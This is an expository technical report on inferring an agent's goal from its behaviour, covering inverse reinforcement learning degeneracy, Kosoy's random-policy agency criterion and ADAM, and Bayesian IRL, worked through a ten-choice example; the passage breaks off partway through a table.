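# Inferring an agent's goal: the random-policy agency criterion, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

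## The problem of reading a goal from behavior

Inferring an agent's goal means working backwards from its actions and their effects to the utility function it is pursuing. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a driver or a piece of software, and a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Inferring a goal is the inverse of planning, which starts with a goal and a description of the world and looks for good behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that studies this inverse problem, usually for goals that take the form of a reward function, which scores individual steps.

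People infer goals from behavior for different reasons. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a self-driving car that has to predict how the driver in the next lane will respond when it merges into a congested freeway. It also recounts how researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced maneuvers. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) mentions a psychologist who studies what motivates a mouse. Inferring the goal can also work better than copying the behavior, because a copied rule of action tends to fail when the world changes. Arora and Doshi point out that even a different amount of noise in the effects of actions can make the copied rule useless, while the reward function still applies.

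This report covers three methods for inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, proposed the random-policy agency criterion, which gives a candidate utility function a higher score when fewer random policies would do as well on it as the agent did, and a lower score when the function is more complicated. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and maximum-entropy IRL model the agent as a noisy maximizer and calculate how probable its behavior would be under each candidate goal.

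### Policies, environments, rewards and utilities

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to every history of actions and observations either a single action, if the policy is deterministic, or a probability distribution over actions, if it is stochastic. In much of the literature, the policy depends only on the current state.

Predicting what a policy would bring about requires an environment model, which describes what follows from each action. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ for arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The MDP without its reward function is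 the environment, which an observer in IRL is typically given.

A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores single steps. A utility function $U$ scores whole histories, and $U(\pi)$ stands for its expected value when the agent follows $\pi$. Any reward function yields a utility function by summation:

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

A policy is optimal for $U$ if no other policy has a higher $U(\pi)$. IRL also often uses the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

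An example small enough to work by hand will serve for all the methods. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R) ten times in a row and observes nothing in between. Since nothing it sees can affect what it does, a deterministic policy is just a string of ten letters, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them. The agent plays RRRRRRRLRR, that is, right every time except the eighth. Four candidate utilities compete to describe what it was after, with no discounting:

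| Utility | What it scores | Value for RRRRRRRLRR | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count | the number of Rs | 9 | 10 |
| Last | 1 if the final choice is R, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 1 for the exact sequence RRRRRRRLRR, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

Count and Last split easily into rewards for each step, with the step number as the state. Copy does not split this way, because whether the tenth choice is rewarded depends on the previous nine. To write Copy as a reward function, the state needs an added flag that records whether every choice so far has matched. The difference between scoring steps and scoring histories therefore depends partly on how much information the state includes.

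In the example, a single run reveals the agent's entire policy if the agent is deterministic, which makes the observer's task easier. Amin and Singh distinguish this case, where the observer knows the policy, from the more realistic one where the observer sees only trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from actual runs. A trajectory doesn't show what the agent would have done in states it never reached.

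### Why optimality does not pick out a goal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) originally stated the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior in a Markov decision process. The observer knows the environment, assumes that the agent's policy is optimal, and looks for a reward function $R$ under which that policy is optimal.

For a finite set of states, Ng and Russell gave an exact test, which Amin and Singh restate for rewards attached to states. Let the vector $R$ list the reward of each state. Let the matrix $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ everywhere, and $P_\pi$ those when it follows $\pi$. Then $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

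$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

in every component. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the list of how much each state is worth to an agent that follows $\pi$. The inequality then compares two ways of taking the next step, $\pi$'s way and action $a$, with a return to $\pi$ afterwards in both cases. If no such one-step deviation pays in any state, $\pi$ is optimal. The conditions are linear in $R$, so a computer can find solutions cheaply.

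Unfortunately, the condition is too easy to satisfy. If $R = 0$, it reads $0 \geq 0$ for every policy $\pi$. Any other constant reward also satisfies it. The same problem arises for utility functions in general. If $U$ gives every history the value $c$, then $U(\pi) = c$ for every policy, so every policy maximizes $U$. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this problem, called degeneracy. Inverse optimization, a neighboring field that infers the objective of an optimization problem from its solutions, faces the same risk of uninformative estimates, according to *Inverse Optimization* (2021). Amin and Singh show that the zero reward remains consistent with the agent's behavior even if the observer can watch it in any sequence of different environments.

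Suppose one bans constants. The demand for optimality still fails, because of utilities like Copy. Take any history $h^*$ that an agent might produce and define

$$U(h) = 1 \text{ if } h = h^*, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The agent that produced $h^*$ scores 1, the maximum, so its behavior is optimal. This works for every $h^*$, including one generated by coin tosses. Similarly, in a Markov decision process with a known deterministic policy $\pi$, a reward of 1 whenever $a = \pi(s)$ and 0 otherwise makes that policy optimal. We therefore learn nothing about the behavior from the fact that some $U$ makes it optimal. Constant makes every behavior optimal, while Copy makes only the observed behavior optimal, but does so by encoding that behavior in the goal.

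In the ten-choice example, the demand accepts Constant, Last and Copy, so it doesn't decide between them. Worse, it rejects Count, which is probably what most people would guess on seeing nine Rs out of ten. Under Count, the single L left the agent with a score of 9, when ten Rs would have scored 10.

*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes recent work that redefines the task as finding all the reward functions compatible with the policy, rather than just one. This makes the problem well posed, but the set still contains the zero reward, and anyone who wants to use a reward function still has to choose one.

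Ng and Russell's heuristic was to choose the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from suboptimal ones. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) has a simple version, which maximizes the gap in expected reward between the observed policy and a poor one, such as a policy that picks every action with equal probability. A constant reward makes this gap zero, so the method prefers any reward with a positive gap.

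Suppose the observer applies this method to the ten choices, with step rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 and the step number as the state. At each step the gap is half the difference between the reward for the choice the agent made and the reward for the other choice, so it is at most one half. The largest total gap is therefore 5, reached by the reward that gives 1 for every choice that agrees with RRRRRRRLRR and 0 for every other choice. Count gives the agent 9 against a random player's expected 5, a gap of only 4. The reward with the largest gap differs from Copy in giving partial credit, but it also has RRRRRRRLRR as its unique best sequence. Maximizing the gap therefore avoids the first failure but produces the second, at least when the observer allows the reward function to take any form. Restricting that form, for example to a short list of features, can prevent this, but much of the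 work is then in choosing the features.

Another solution, proposed in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020), is to assume that the agent maximizes reward minus a strongly convex penalty on its policy. Each reward function then has a single optimal policy, so a constant reward no longer makes every behavior optimal.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Optimality is a yes-or-no test, and that is why one L was fatal to Count. Probability allows a goal to fit better or worse. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general recipe. One starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity that expresses what one believes before seeing any data. One adds a statistical model of how the data depend on the unknown quantity. After observing the data, one computes the posterior, the updated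 distribution, by Bayes' rule. With a utility function as the unknown and behavior $b$ as the data, the rule is

$$P(U|b) = \frac{P(b|U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{U'} P(b|U')\,P(U')}.$$

The likelihood is $P(b|U)$ treated as a function of the candidate goal $U$, with the behavior $b$ held fixed. The denominator only makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1. If there are only two candidate goals, equally probable at the start, and the behavior is four times as probable under one as under the other, their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the behavior is equally probable under both, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior, however reliable the data are.

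Computing the likelihood requires a model of how an agent with a given goal behaves, which a utility function alone does not provide. If the model assumes that the agent always maximizes utility, RRRRRRRLRR has probability zero under Count, so Count is ruled out however high its prior. If the model allows mistakes, Count remains possible, but the model must specify how probable each mistake is.

### Description complexity

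Copy seems wrong because it has to spell out the entire observed sequence. Algorithmic information theory gives a way to measure how much a description has to spell out. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) defines the complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on some fixed universal computer. A string that repeats "01" 32 times has a short program, but a typical string of coin flips has none much shorter than the string itself. The definition extends to other objects, including computable functions, once we fix a way to encode them as strings. So $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies the utility function $U$.

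The value of $K(U)$ depends on the choice of universal computer, but only up to an additive constant. To move from one universal computer to another, one can put an interpreter in front of each program, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program does. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use the convention that the constant accounts for a fixed program and does not depend on any variable in the expression. A constant of a few hundred bits is negligible for objects with complexities in the millions of bits, but it can easily reverse the order of four small utility functions that differ by a handful of bits. Also, no algorithm computes $K$. Every program found for $U$ sets an upper limit on $K(U)$, so one can approach the value from above, but no general procedure confirms that a shorter program does not exist.

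A complexity measure becomes a prior if simpler functions get more weight, and the standard weight is $2^{-K(U)}$. Hutter notes that any decreasing function of $K$ would express a preference for simplicity, but this one is convenient when the programs form a prefix code, in which no program is the beginning of another. If each bit is chosen by a coin toss, a given program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and two different programs can never both come up in the same run of tosses, so the probabilities sum to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

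In the ten-choice example the code lengths are stipulations, chosen for illustration. Constant costs 1 bit, Count 4, Last 5 and Copy 13. Copy is really one of 1,024 utilities, one for each sequence the agent might have played, and the price has to be the same for all of them if the choice of code is not to depend on the data. With 13 bits for every possible target the sum is

$$2^{-1} + 2^{-4} + 2^{-5} + 1{,}024 \times 2^{-13} = 0.71875,$$

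which satisfies the Kraft inequality and leaves room for other utilities. One can think of the 13 bits as ten to name the target sequence and three to state what to do with it. At 10 bits each, the 1,024 versions of Copy would use up the whole sum by themselves, with nothing left for Constant, Count or Last.

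## Kosoy's criterion: how few random policies do as well

A short code makes a utility function $U$ plausible before we observe the agent. Kosoy measures how well $U$ fits the agent's behavior by the fraction of random policies that do at least as well on $U$ as the agent did. If half of them do, the agent has shown no particular skill at $U$. If one in a million does, $U$ is a serious candidate, unless somebody built $U$ to fit the behavior. The penalty for complexity is meant to guard against this.

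### The definition

The definition comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel about agents that are part of the universe they reason about. It uses losses, where lower numbers are better, rather than utilities:

$$g(G\,|\,\xi;\zeta,L) := -\log \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\left[L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi,\zeta) \leq L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*,\zeta)\right].$$

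- $G$ is the agent, which in this theory is a program. $G^*$ is the policy that the program actually carries out.
- $\ulcorner G\urcorner$ is the program's code. It appears because a goal can refer to the agent that has it. "Maximize my own happiness" depends on who the agent is, and "maximize Alice's happiness" does not.
- $\zeta$ is a prior over hypotheses about the universe.
- $L$ is the loss function, the candidate goal.
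- $L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi,\zeta)$ is the expected loss if the agent had followed $\pi$. Hypotheses in this theory may leave some probabilities open, and then the loss is the worst expected value that they allow.
- $\xi$ is the baseline policy distribution, from which the random policies come.

Most of the difficulty comes from $L_{\text{pol}}$. If the agent is part of the universe, even defining what would have happened had it behaved differently takes some work, and the theory uses a construction called the bridge transform to do it. Kosoy also has a simpler, "cartesian" version, which is enough for the ten choices. In this version, the agent and its environment are separate and exchange actions and observations. She advises people who want to study the measure to start there.

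In terms of utilities, with $\pi^*$ for the agent's policy, the definition becomes

$$p(U) = \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\left[U(\pi) \geq U(\pi^*)\right], \qquad g(U) = -\log_2 p(U).$$

Here $p(U)$ is the tail probability and $g(U)$ is the agency score. Each extra bit of $g$ halves the share of random policies that do as well.

Policies that tie with the agent count as doing as well. Every policy ties with the agent on Constant, so $p = 1$ and $g = 0$. If only strictly better policies counted, $p$ would be zero and $g$ infinite for Constant and every other utility that the agent maximizes. Counting ties therefore removes the first of the two failures of the optimality test, even before the criterion accounts for complexity.

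### From the score to a goal

The score measures how good the agent is at a particular $U$. To infer which $U$ the agent has, Kosoy combines the score with the simplicity prior:

$$\Pr[U] \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{p(U)}.$$

The right-hand side equals $2^{g(U)-K(U)}$, so the most probable goal is the one with the highest net score $g(U) - K(U)$, and each extra bit of net score doubles a goal's odds relative to its rivals. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with $1/p(U)$ in place of the likelihood, but this resemblance doesn't settle whether the substitution is justified.

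The highest net score a system gets under any utility function also measures how much of an agent it is. A system that no simple utility function describes well gets a low score under all of them. For example, a table does very well under a utility function that rewards its exact state, but specifying that state takes more bits than the table's performance adds to the score.

Kosoy presented the inference rule in a talk, and it was published in someone else's summary of that talk. The summary at first had the inequality reversed, because its author worked with utilities and Kosoy with losses. A reader noticed that a skilled agent would then get a probability close to 1 and a score close to zero, and the author checked with Kosoy and corrected it. In the ten-choice example, the reversed inequality would have given Count a score of about 0.001 bits and the other three utilities zero, so Constant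 would have ranked first only because it is the simplest.

Kosoy is more confident in the definition of $g$ than in the inference rule. She expects the definition to be close to correct, though the details are debatable. She also expects some rule of this kind to work, but has called the specific formula a best guess after thinking about it briefly, and said she would trust it more once someone had proved theorems showing that it behaves as it should.

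### The ten choices, scored

Let $\xi$ be uniform, so that each of the 1,024 sequences is equally likely. Under Count, eleven sequences do at least as well as RRRRRRRLRR: the ten with a single L and the one with none. Under Last, half of all sequences do at least as well, and under Copy only the agent's own sequence does. The results below use the code lengths stipulated earlier.

| Utility | Sequences that do as well | $p(U)$ | $g(U)$ in bits | $K(U)$ in bits | Net score | Posterior |
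|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.077 |
| Count | 11 | 11/1,024 | 6.54 | 4 | 2.54 | 0.894 |
| Last | 512 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0.010 |
| Copy | 1 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 13 | −3 | 0.019 |

Count wins easily, even though it is the only one of the four that the agent failed to maximize. The stray L lowers its $g$ to 6.54 bits, from the 10 bits that ten Rs would have given. Copy has the highest agency score of the four, 10 bits, which is the maximum possible when the rarest policy has probability 1/1,024. It loses because it takes 13 bits to state.

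The posterior treats the four utilities as the only candidates. There are also 1,023 variants of Copy with other target sequences, and the agent scores zero on all of them. Every random policy scores at least zero, so each variant has $p = 1$ and its weight stays at the prior value of $2^{-13}$. Including them all lowers Count's posterior only from 0.894 to 0.877.

Under this rule, Count stops being the better explanation if the agent plays too few Rs. If the agent had played only eight, 56 sequences would have done as well, giving Count a net score of 0.19 bits, still above Constant's −1. With seven Rs, the number of sequences rises to 176 and Count's net score falls to −1.46. Constant is then the better explanation, so in effect the behavior gives no good reason to credit the agent with wanting Rs.

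### Which random policies?

Everything so far used a uniform $\xi$. That is the obvious choice, and for longer behavior it is a bad one.

Take an agent that makes 1,000 choices and goes right every time except on every tenth step, when it goes left. Suppose a 20-bit program can generate this sequence. The Copy utility for it then needs only those 20 bits, plus some constant $c$ for the instruction "give 1 if the choices match this program's output, otherwise 0". Under a uniform $\xi$, the chance of matching all 1,000 choices is $2^{-1000}$. So

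$$g(\text{Copy}) - K(\text{Copy}) = 1000 - (20 + c) = 980 - c.$$

Count scores only 535 bits, because the agent went right 900 times out of 1,000 and the probability of doing so at least that often by chance is about $2^{-535}$. Unless $c$ is enormous, Copy scores more than 400 bits higher. Under this rule, we would conclude with near certainty that the agent wanted to perform exactly that sequence.

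The ten-choice example avoided this only because its code uses 13 bits for every target sequence, however regular. The true $K$ is smaller for a regular target. The difference is small with ten choices, but with 1,000 it may be hundreds of bits.

More generally, if a program of length $K(\pi^*)$ generates a sequence of $n$ left-or-right choices, the Copy utility for that sequence gets a net score of $n - K(\pi^*) - c$. This score measures how far the behavior can be compressed. It is around zero or below for coin flips, large for a clock, and close to the maximum for a rock that "chooses" to do nothing 1,000 times in a row. So with a uniform $\xi$, the criterion measures how regular the behavior is, not whether the system has a goal.

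A reader of the summary illustrated this problem with a person. If $\xi$ is uniform over action sequences, the reader wrote, and a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, then under the rule the person's utility would seem to be 1 if they act exactly as a copy of that brain would, and 0 otherwise. The reader wasn't sure it was plausible that a person takes that many actions.

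Someone replied that the objection doesn't need the reader's original condition. Specifying one more action lengthens the program for Copy by one symbol and divides $p$ by the number of available actions, so Copy's score should grow without limit. This seems to confuse symbols with bits. Naming one of $n$ possible actions takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and $g$ rises by the same amount, so spelling out the behavior one action at a time gains nothing. Copy's score rises only if a description shorter than the list of actions generates them, so the reader was right to include that condition.

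The reply was right, though, that the remedy is to give simpler policies more weight in $\xi$. Kosoy had already suggested a simplicity prior for $\xi$ when she gave the definition.

### Why a simple policy can't score highly

Let $\xi(\pi)$ be proportional to $2^{-K(\pi)}$. The agent's own policy always does as well as itself, so $p(U)$ is at least the probability that $\xi$ gives to $\pi^*$. It follows that for every utility function $U$,

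$$g(U) \leq K(\pi^*) + \text{constant}.$$

The number of bits by which an agent outperforms random policies can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe its policy. In the 1,000-step example, the limit is about 20 bits instead of 1,000. The Copy utility still takes $20 + c$ bits to describe, so its 980-bit surplus disappears.

The bound holds however Copy is encoded. Anyone who has a program for Copy can recover the target sequence by trying all $2^{1000}$ sequences until one scores 1. Copy can therefore be simpler than the policy by at most a constant, and its net score can exceed zero by at most a constant.

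Count also scores poorly. "Always go right" has a very short program and beats the agent under Count, so random draws from the new $\xi$ do at least as well as the agent quite often. The agent barely qualifies as an agent under any utility, which is reasonable because a 20-bit program can imitate it. A policy gets a high net score only if it is complicated, the utility is much simpler than the policy, and simpler policies do worse on that utility.

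The choice of $\xi$ can change which goal ranks highest, even for sequences of ten choices. Suppose that half of the probability stays uniform over all sequences, and the other half is split equally among four simple patterns: all R, all L, and the two alternating sequences. All R then has a probability of more than 1/8, which raises Count's tail probability to about 0.13. Count's score drops from 6.54 to 2.94 bits, and subtracting its 4-bit penalty leaves a net score of −1.06. Constant, still at −1, narrowly overtakes it. The posteriors are 0.387 for Constant, 0.371 for Count, 0.194 for Copy and 0.048 for Last.

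The behavior and the code lengths are the same as before. Only the probability of seeing a long run of Rs from something with no goal has changed. The second $\xi$ describes goalless behavior better if the agent is a button that tends to stick, while the first is better if coin flips are the realistic alternative. An observer who uses Kosoy's criterion has to choose between them, and the data don't determine that choice.

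### Earlier and later versions

Before she used random policies, Kosoy tried to define goal-directed behavior by comparing complexities directly. She started by requiring the policy to be optimal for some utility function and some prior over environments. Utilities like Copy make this requirement too easy to meet, and so do some priors. Under a prior in which any departure from the agent's actual behavior leads to disaster, that behavior is optimal for almost any goal. Both the utility function and the prior therefore need a complexity limit.

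Because complexity is defined only up to a constant, Kosoy wanted the policy to be much more complex than the utility and the prior together. This seemed impossible at first, because "the optimal policy for utility $U$ and prior $\zeta$" is itself a description of the policy, with length only $K(U) + K(\zeta)$ plus a constant. For example, a program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game is short, though nobody could run it.

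Her first solution was to charge for computation as well as length. She defined a cost $C$ that adds up the length of a program, the time and space it needs to produce the policy, and the time and space the policy needs to run. The times enter as logarithms, so that searching through all strings of $n$ bits costs about as much as writing $n$ bits into the program. A policy $\pi$ then has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility $U$ and a prior $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well satisfies

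$$C(\pi') \geq D_{\text{KL}}(\zeta_0 \| \zeta) + C(U) + g.$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}(\zeta_0\|\zeta)$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, penalizes the prior $\zeta$ for departing from a reference prior $\zeta_0$ that favors simple environments. Any policy that does as well as the agent must take at least $g$ bits more to specify than the goal and beliefs that explain the agent. A utility function that encodes the policy takes about as many bits as the policy itself, so $g$ is roughly zero.

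Kosoy later realized that the definition also works with plain description length, using the Solomonoff prior as the reference prior. The Solomonoff prior weights every computable environment by its simplicity. No program computes this prior, so describing a policy as "the optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" no longer gives a short program for it.

Kosoy also noted a link to optimization power, an older measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The optimization power behind an outcome is minus the logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. For a fixed utility and prior, Kosoy remarked, her $g$ is essentially this measure applied to policies instead of outcomes, with each policy weighted by $2^{-C}$. The link is explicit in the version with random policies, where the weighting is $\xi$.

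Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out her plan for a mathematical theory of agents, returns to comparing complexities. Its measure is called ADAM, for Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure:

$$g(\pi) := \sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\right),$$

where the minimum runs over all policies $\pi'$ that do at least as well as $\pi$ on $U$. $M$ is a universal computer, and it stands for the agent's beliefs, because each universal computer has its own Solomonoff prior. $K(U,M)$ is the cost of stating the goal and the beliefs together. So ADAM takes the shortest program that matches the agent, subtracts the cost of the explanation, and picks the explanation that leaves the most. The physicalist definition, by contrast, takes the prior $\zeta$ as given.

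*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four properties of ADAM:

- AIXI, an idealized agent that plans perfectly under a Solomonoff prior, has an infinite score. (In infra-Bayesian physicalism no agent does, because there every agent is a program and AIXI is not computable.)
- No computable policy scores more than about its own complexity, the same bound as for random policies under a simplicity-weighted $\xi$. Kosoy reads the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.
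- The bound is not idle. At every level, there are computable policies that come close to it.
- Switching to a different universal computer changes the score by at most a constant.

For a policy that a machine with $n$ internal states can carry out, the second property gives an upper limit that grows like $n \log n$. Kosoy leaves open whether such small machines ever reach values close to this limit.

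The random-policy criterion appears in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* as a variant of ADAM that uses the logarithm of $1/p$ instead of the length of the shortest program. The two numbers can differ. If a great many policies of the same complexity do as well as the agent, a random draw is much more likely to pick one of them, but the shortest program is no shorter. However, a large family of good policies often has a short description, which brings the two numbers closer. Whether they always agree up to a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers the shortest-program version because she could prove the third property for it. For the random-policy version, she knows only that scores can be arbitrarily high.

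Another variant averages over goals and beliefs instead of picking the best pair. With the beliefs fixed, as in the ten-choice example, the difference is small. The best single goal gives the agent 2.54 bits, while summing $2^{-K(U)}/p(U)$ over all four goals gives 6.51, whose base-2 logarithm is 2.70 bits. Dividing each goal's weight by this sum gives the posteriors in the table.

Because no policy can score more than its complexity, a short program gets a low score even if it is brilliant, and explicit optimizers can be very short. One reader of the agenda described an approximation to AIXI whose time limit grows so fast that a few more bits of program allow vastly more search. Such a policy might be superb at its goal and still look barely agentic, because another short program can do what it does. Kosoy agreed that the problem is real. She regards the version of ADAM without computational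 limits as a toy model, and expects a realistic version to penalize computation, as her first definition did. Until someone develops that version, a low score does not show that an agent is weak.

Kosoy also expects high scores to be rare. The bound means that no short deterministic program can output a highly agentic policy, but it doesn't rule out getting one by chance, since most long random strings are complex. She conjectures that the average score of a randomly generated policy exceeds the complexity of the procedure that generated it by at most a constant.

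### What the measure is for

Kosoy wants to use the measure in an AI that identifies its user and pursues the user's goals without anyone having to write them down. The design, which she first called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), remains informal. The AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It narrows these down to the user, infers the user's utility function, and acts to maximize it.

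The AI uses the agency score in three ways. First, infinitely many programs would produce the behavior that the AI has observed, so it picks the one with the highest net score $g - K$ as its model of the precursor. Second, $g$ helps it tell precursors apart. A far more intelligent being might simulate the AI's surroundings to pass for its user. Such a being would probably have a much higher $g$ than any human, so the AI can reject candidates whose scores fall outside the human range. Third, the AI uses the inference rule to find the user's utility function. It considers only the user as they were before it existed, so that it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

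One objection to the third step follows from the formula. Compare a utility that measures happiness by certain chemical states of the brain with one that measures what people would value if they were much wiser. An ordinary person's behavior probably serves both about equally well, so $p$ is about the same for each, and the result depends on $K$. The chemical utility is likely to be simpler, so the formula would favor it. An AI that maximized it might conclude that people are best off as brains in vats.

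*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames the design Physicalist Superimitation. Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and producing behavior that pursues the same goals much better. Kosoy contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which usually aims to match the observed agent, or to outperform it only by making fewer random errors.

It is hard for an imitator to both infer an agent's goal and pursue it more effectively than the agent does. Presumably the goal can be inferred almost perfectly only as $g$ goes to infinity, but an agent with infinite $g$ is already optimal, so the imitator can't improve on it. For any finite $g$, mistakes about the goal might cancel out whatever the imitator gains by pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy answers that the imitator needs an advantage the original agent lacked. It could have more ways to act and observe, but she prefers to give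 it more computing power, so that it can work out what the original had no time to.

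## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Kosoy's criterion compares the agent with random policies. It doesn't specify how an agent with a given goal would behave, except that the agent would do well. Bayesian IRL starts with a model of this behavior, in which the agent usually takes good actions and sometimes takes bad ones.

### The model

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir introduced the approach with a small environment in which an agent keeps returning to state 1, where its preferred action leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain this behavior, so returning a single reward function hides most of the uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a probability distribution over reward functions.

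The data are pairs $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_k,a_k)$ of a state and the action the agent took there. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximize its total reward, and isn't, for example, taking random actions to explore. They also assume that its policy depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time, so the probabilities of the separate pairs can be multiplied. Let $Q^*(s,a;R)$ be the optimal Q-value, that is, the Q-value under reward function $R$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The probability of one observation is then

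$$P(s_i,a_i|R) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\,e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)},$$

where $Z_i$ is a normalizing constant and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, expresses how much confidence the observer has in the agent's ability to choose well.

The prior can reflect whatever the observer knows about the problem. Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states and usually treat them as independent. An observer with no opinion about the rewards can use a uniform prior between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centered on zero is better. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. They state that, when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward under a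 Laplacian prior.

### The normalizing constant

$Z_i$ depends on $R$, because it has to make the probabilities sum to 1 and the Q-values change with the reward function. In the posterior, however, Ramachandran and Amir collect all the constants into a single $Z'$ that does not depend on $R$:

$$P(R|O) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,e^{\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)}\,P(R),$$

with $O$ for the observations. They remark that $Z'$ is hard to compute, but that their sampler only needs the ratio of two posterior probabilities, in which it cancels. $Z'$ does cancel, but the $Z_i$ don't, and the formula has lost them.

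Raising the reward of a state never lowers any optimal Q-value. Under a uniform prior, the formula as printed, without the normalizer, is therefore highest when every state has the reward $R_{\max}$, which is the degenerate solution that IRL is supposed to avoid. In the ten-choice example, a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent chooses, gives Q-values of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, which sum to 55. Under Count the sum is 54, because of the single L. With $\beta = 2$, the formula makes the constant reward more probable than Count by a factor of $e^{110}/e^{108} \approx 7.4$, though the constant reward gives the agent no reason to prefer R to L. It's hard to see how the paper's experiments could have gone well with this posterior, so their code may have kept the normalizer.

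Later work normalizes separately in each state. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), write the likelihood as

$$P(O|R) = \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a;R)}}.$$

Each factor is a softmax, a standard way to turn a list of values into probabilities, so only the differences between the Q-values in a state now matter. Every constant reward gives any sequence of ten choices the same probability, $2^{-10}$, as it should.

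### What β assumes about mistakes

Under the softmax, the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference in their Q-values:

$$\frac{P(a|s)}{P(b|s)} = e^{\beta\,[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)]}.$$

The agent therefore makes small mistakes more often than large ones. With two actions and $\beta = 2$, it picks the worse one 45% of the time if that action's value is 0.1 lower, 12% of the time if it is 1 lower, and 1.8% of the time if it is 2 lower. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the agent approaches a perfect maximizer, and a single mistake again rules a goal out. The size of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

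The model also treats mistakes as independent, so an agent that errs today is no more likely to make the same error tomorrow. But people often repeat the same mistake, such as giving in to the same temptation every evening, and the model wrongly infers a preference from the pattern.

The ten choices show how quickly this happens. Suppose a faulty button always turns the eighth choice into an L, so the agent plays RRRRRRRLRR in every run. At $\beta = 2$, each run multiplies the odds of Copy against Count by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. With the code lengths stipulated earlier, Copy starts at odds of 1 to 512. After three runs Count is still slightly ahead, but after four Copy leads by almost 6 to 1, and the observer would conclude that the agent wanted the L.

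### The ten choices at β = 2

A single run favors Count over Last. Under Count, choosing R is worth one point more than choosing L at every step, so the agent picks R with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$. A sequence of nine Rs and one L has probability $0.881^9 \times 0.119 = 0.038$. Dividing this by $1/1{,}024$, the probability of the same sequence under uniformly random choice, gives a likelihood ratio of 38.9. Under Last, the first nine choices don't matter, so the agent makes them uniformly at random, and only the tenth provides evidence.

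| Utility | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Prior weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00098 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.165 |
| Count | 0.0380 | 38.9 | 1/16 | 0.805 |
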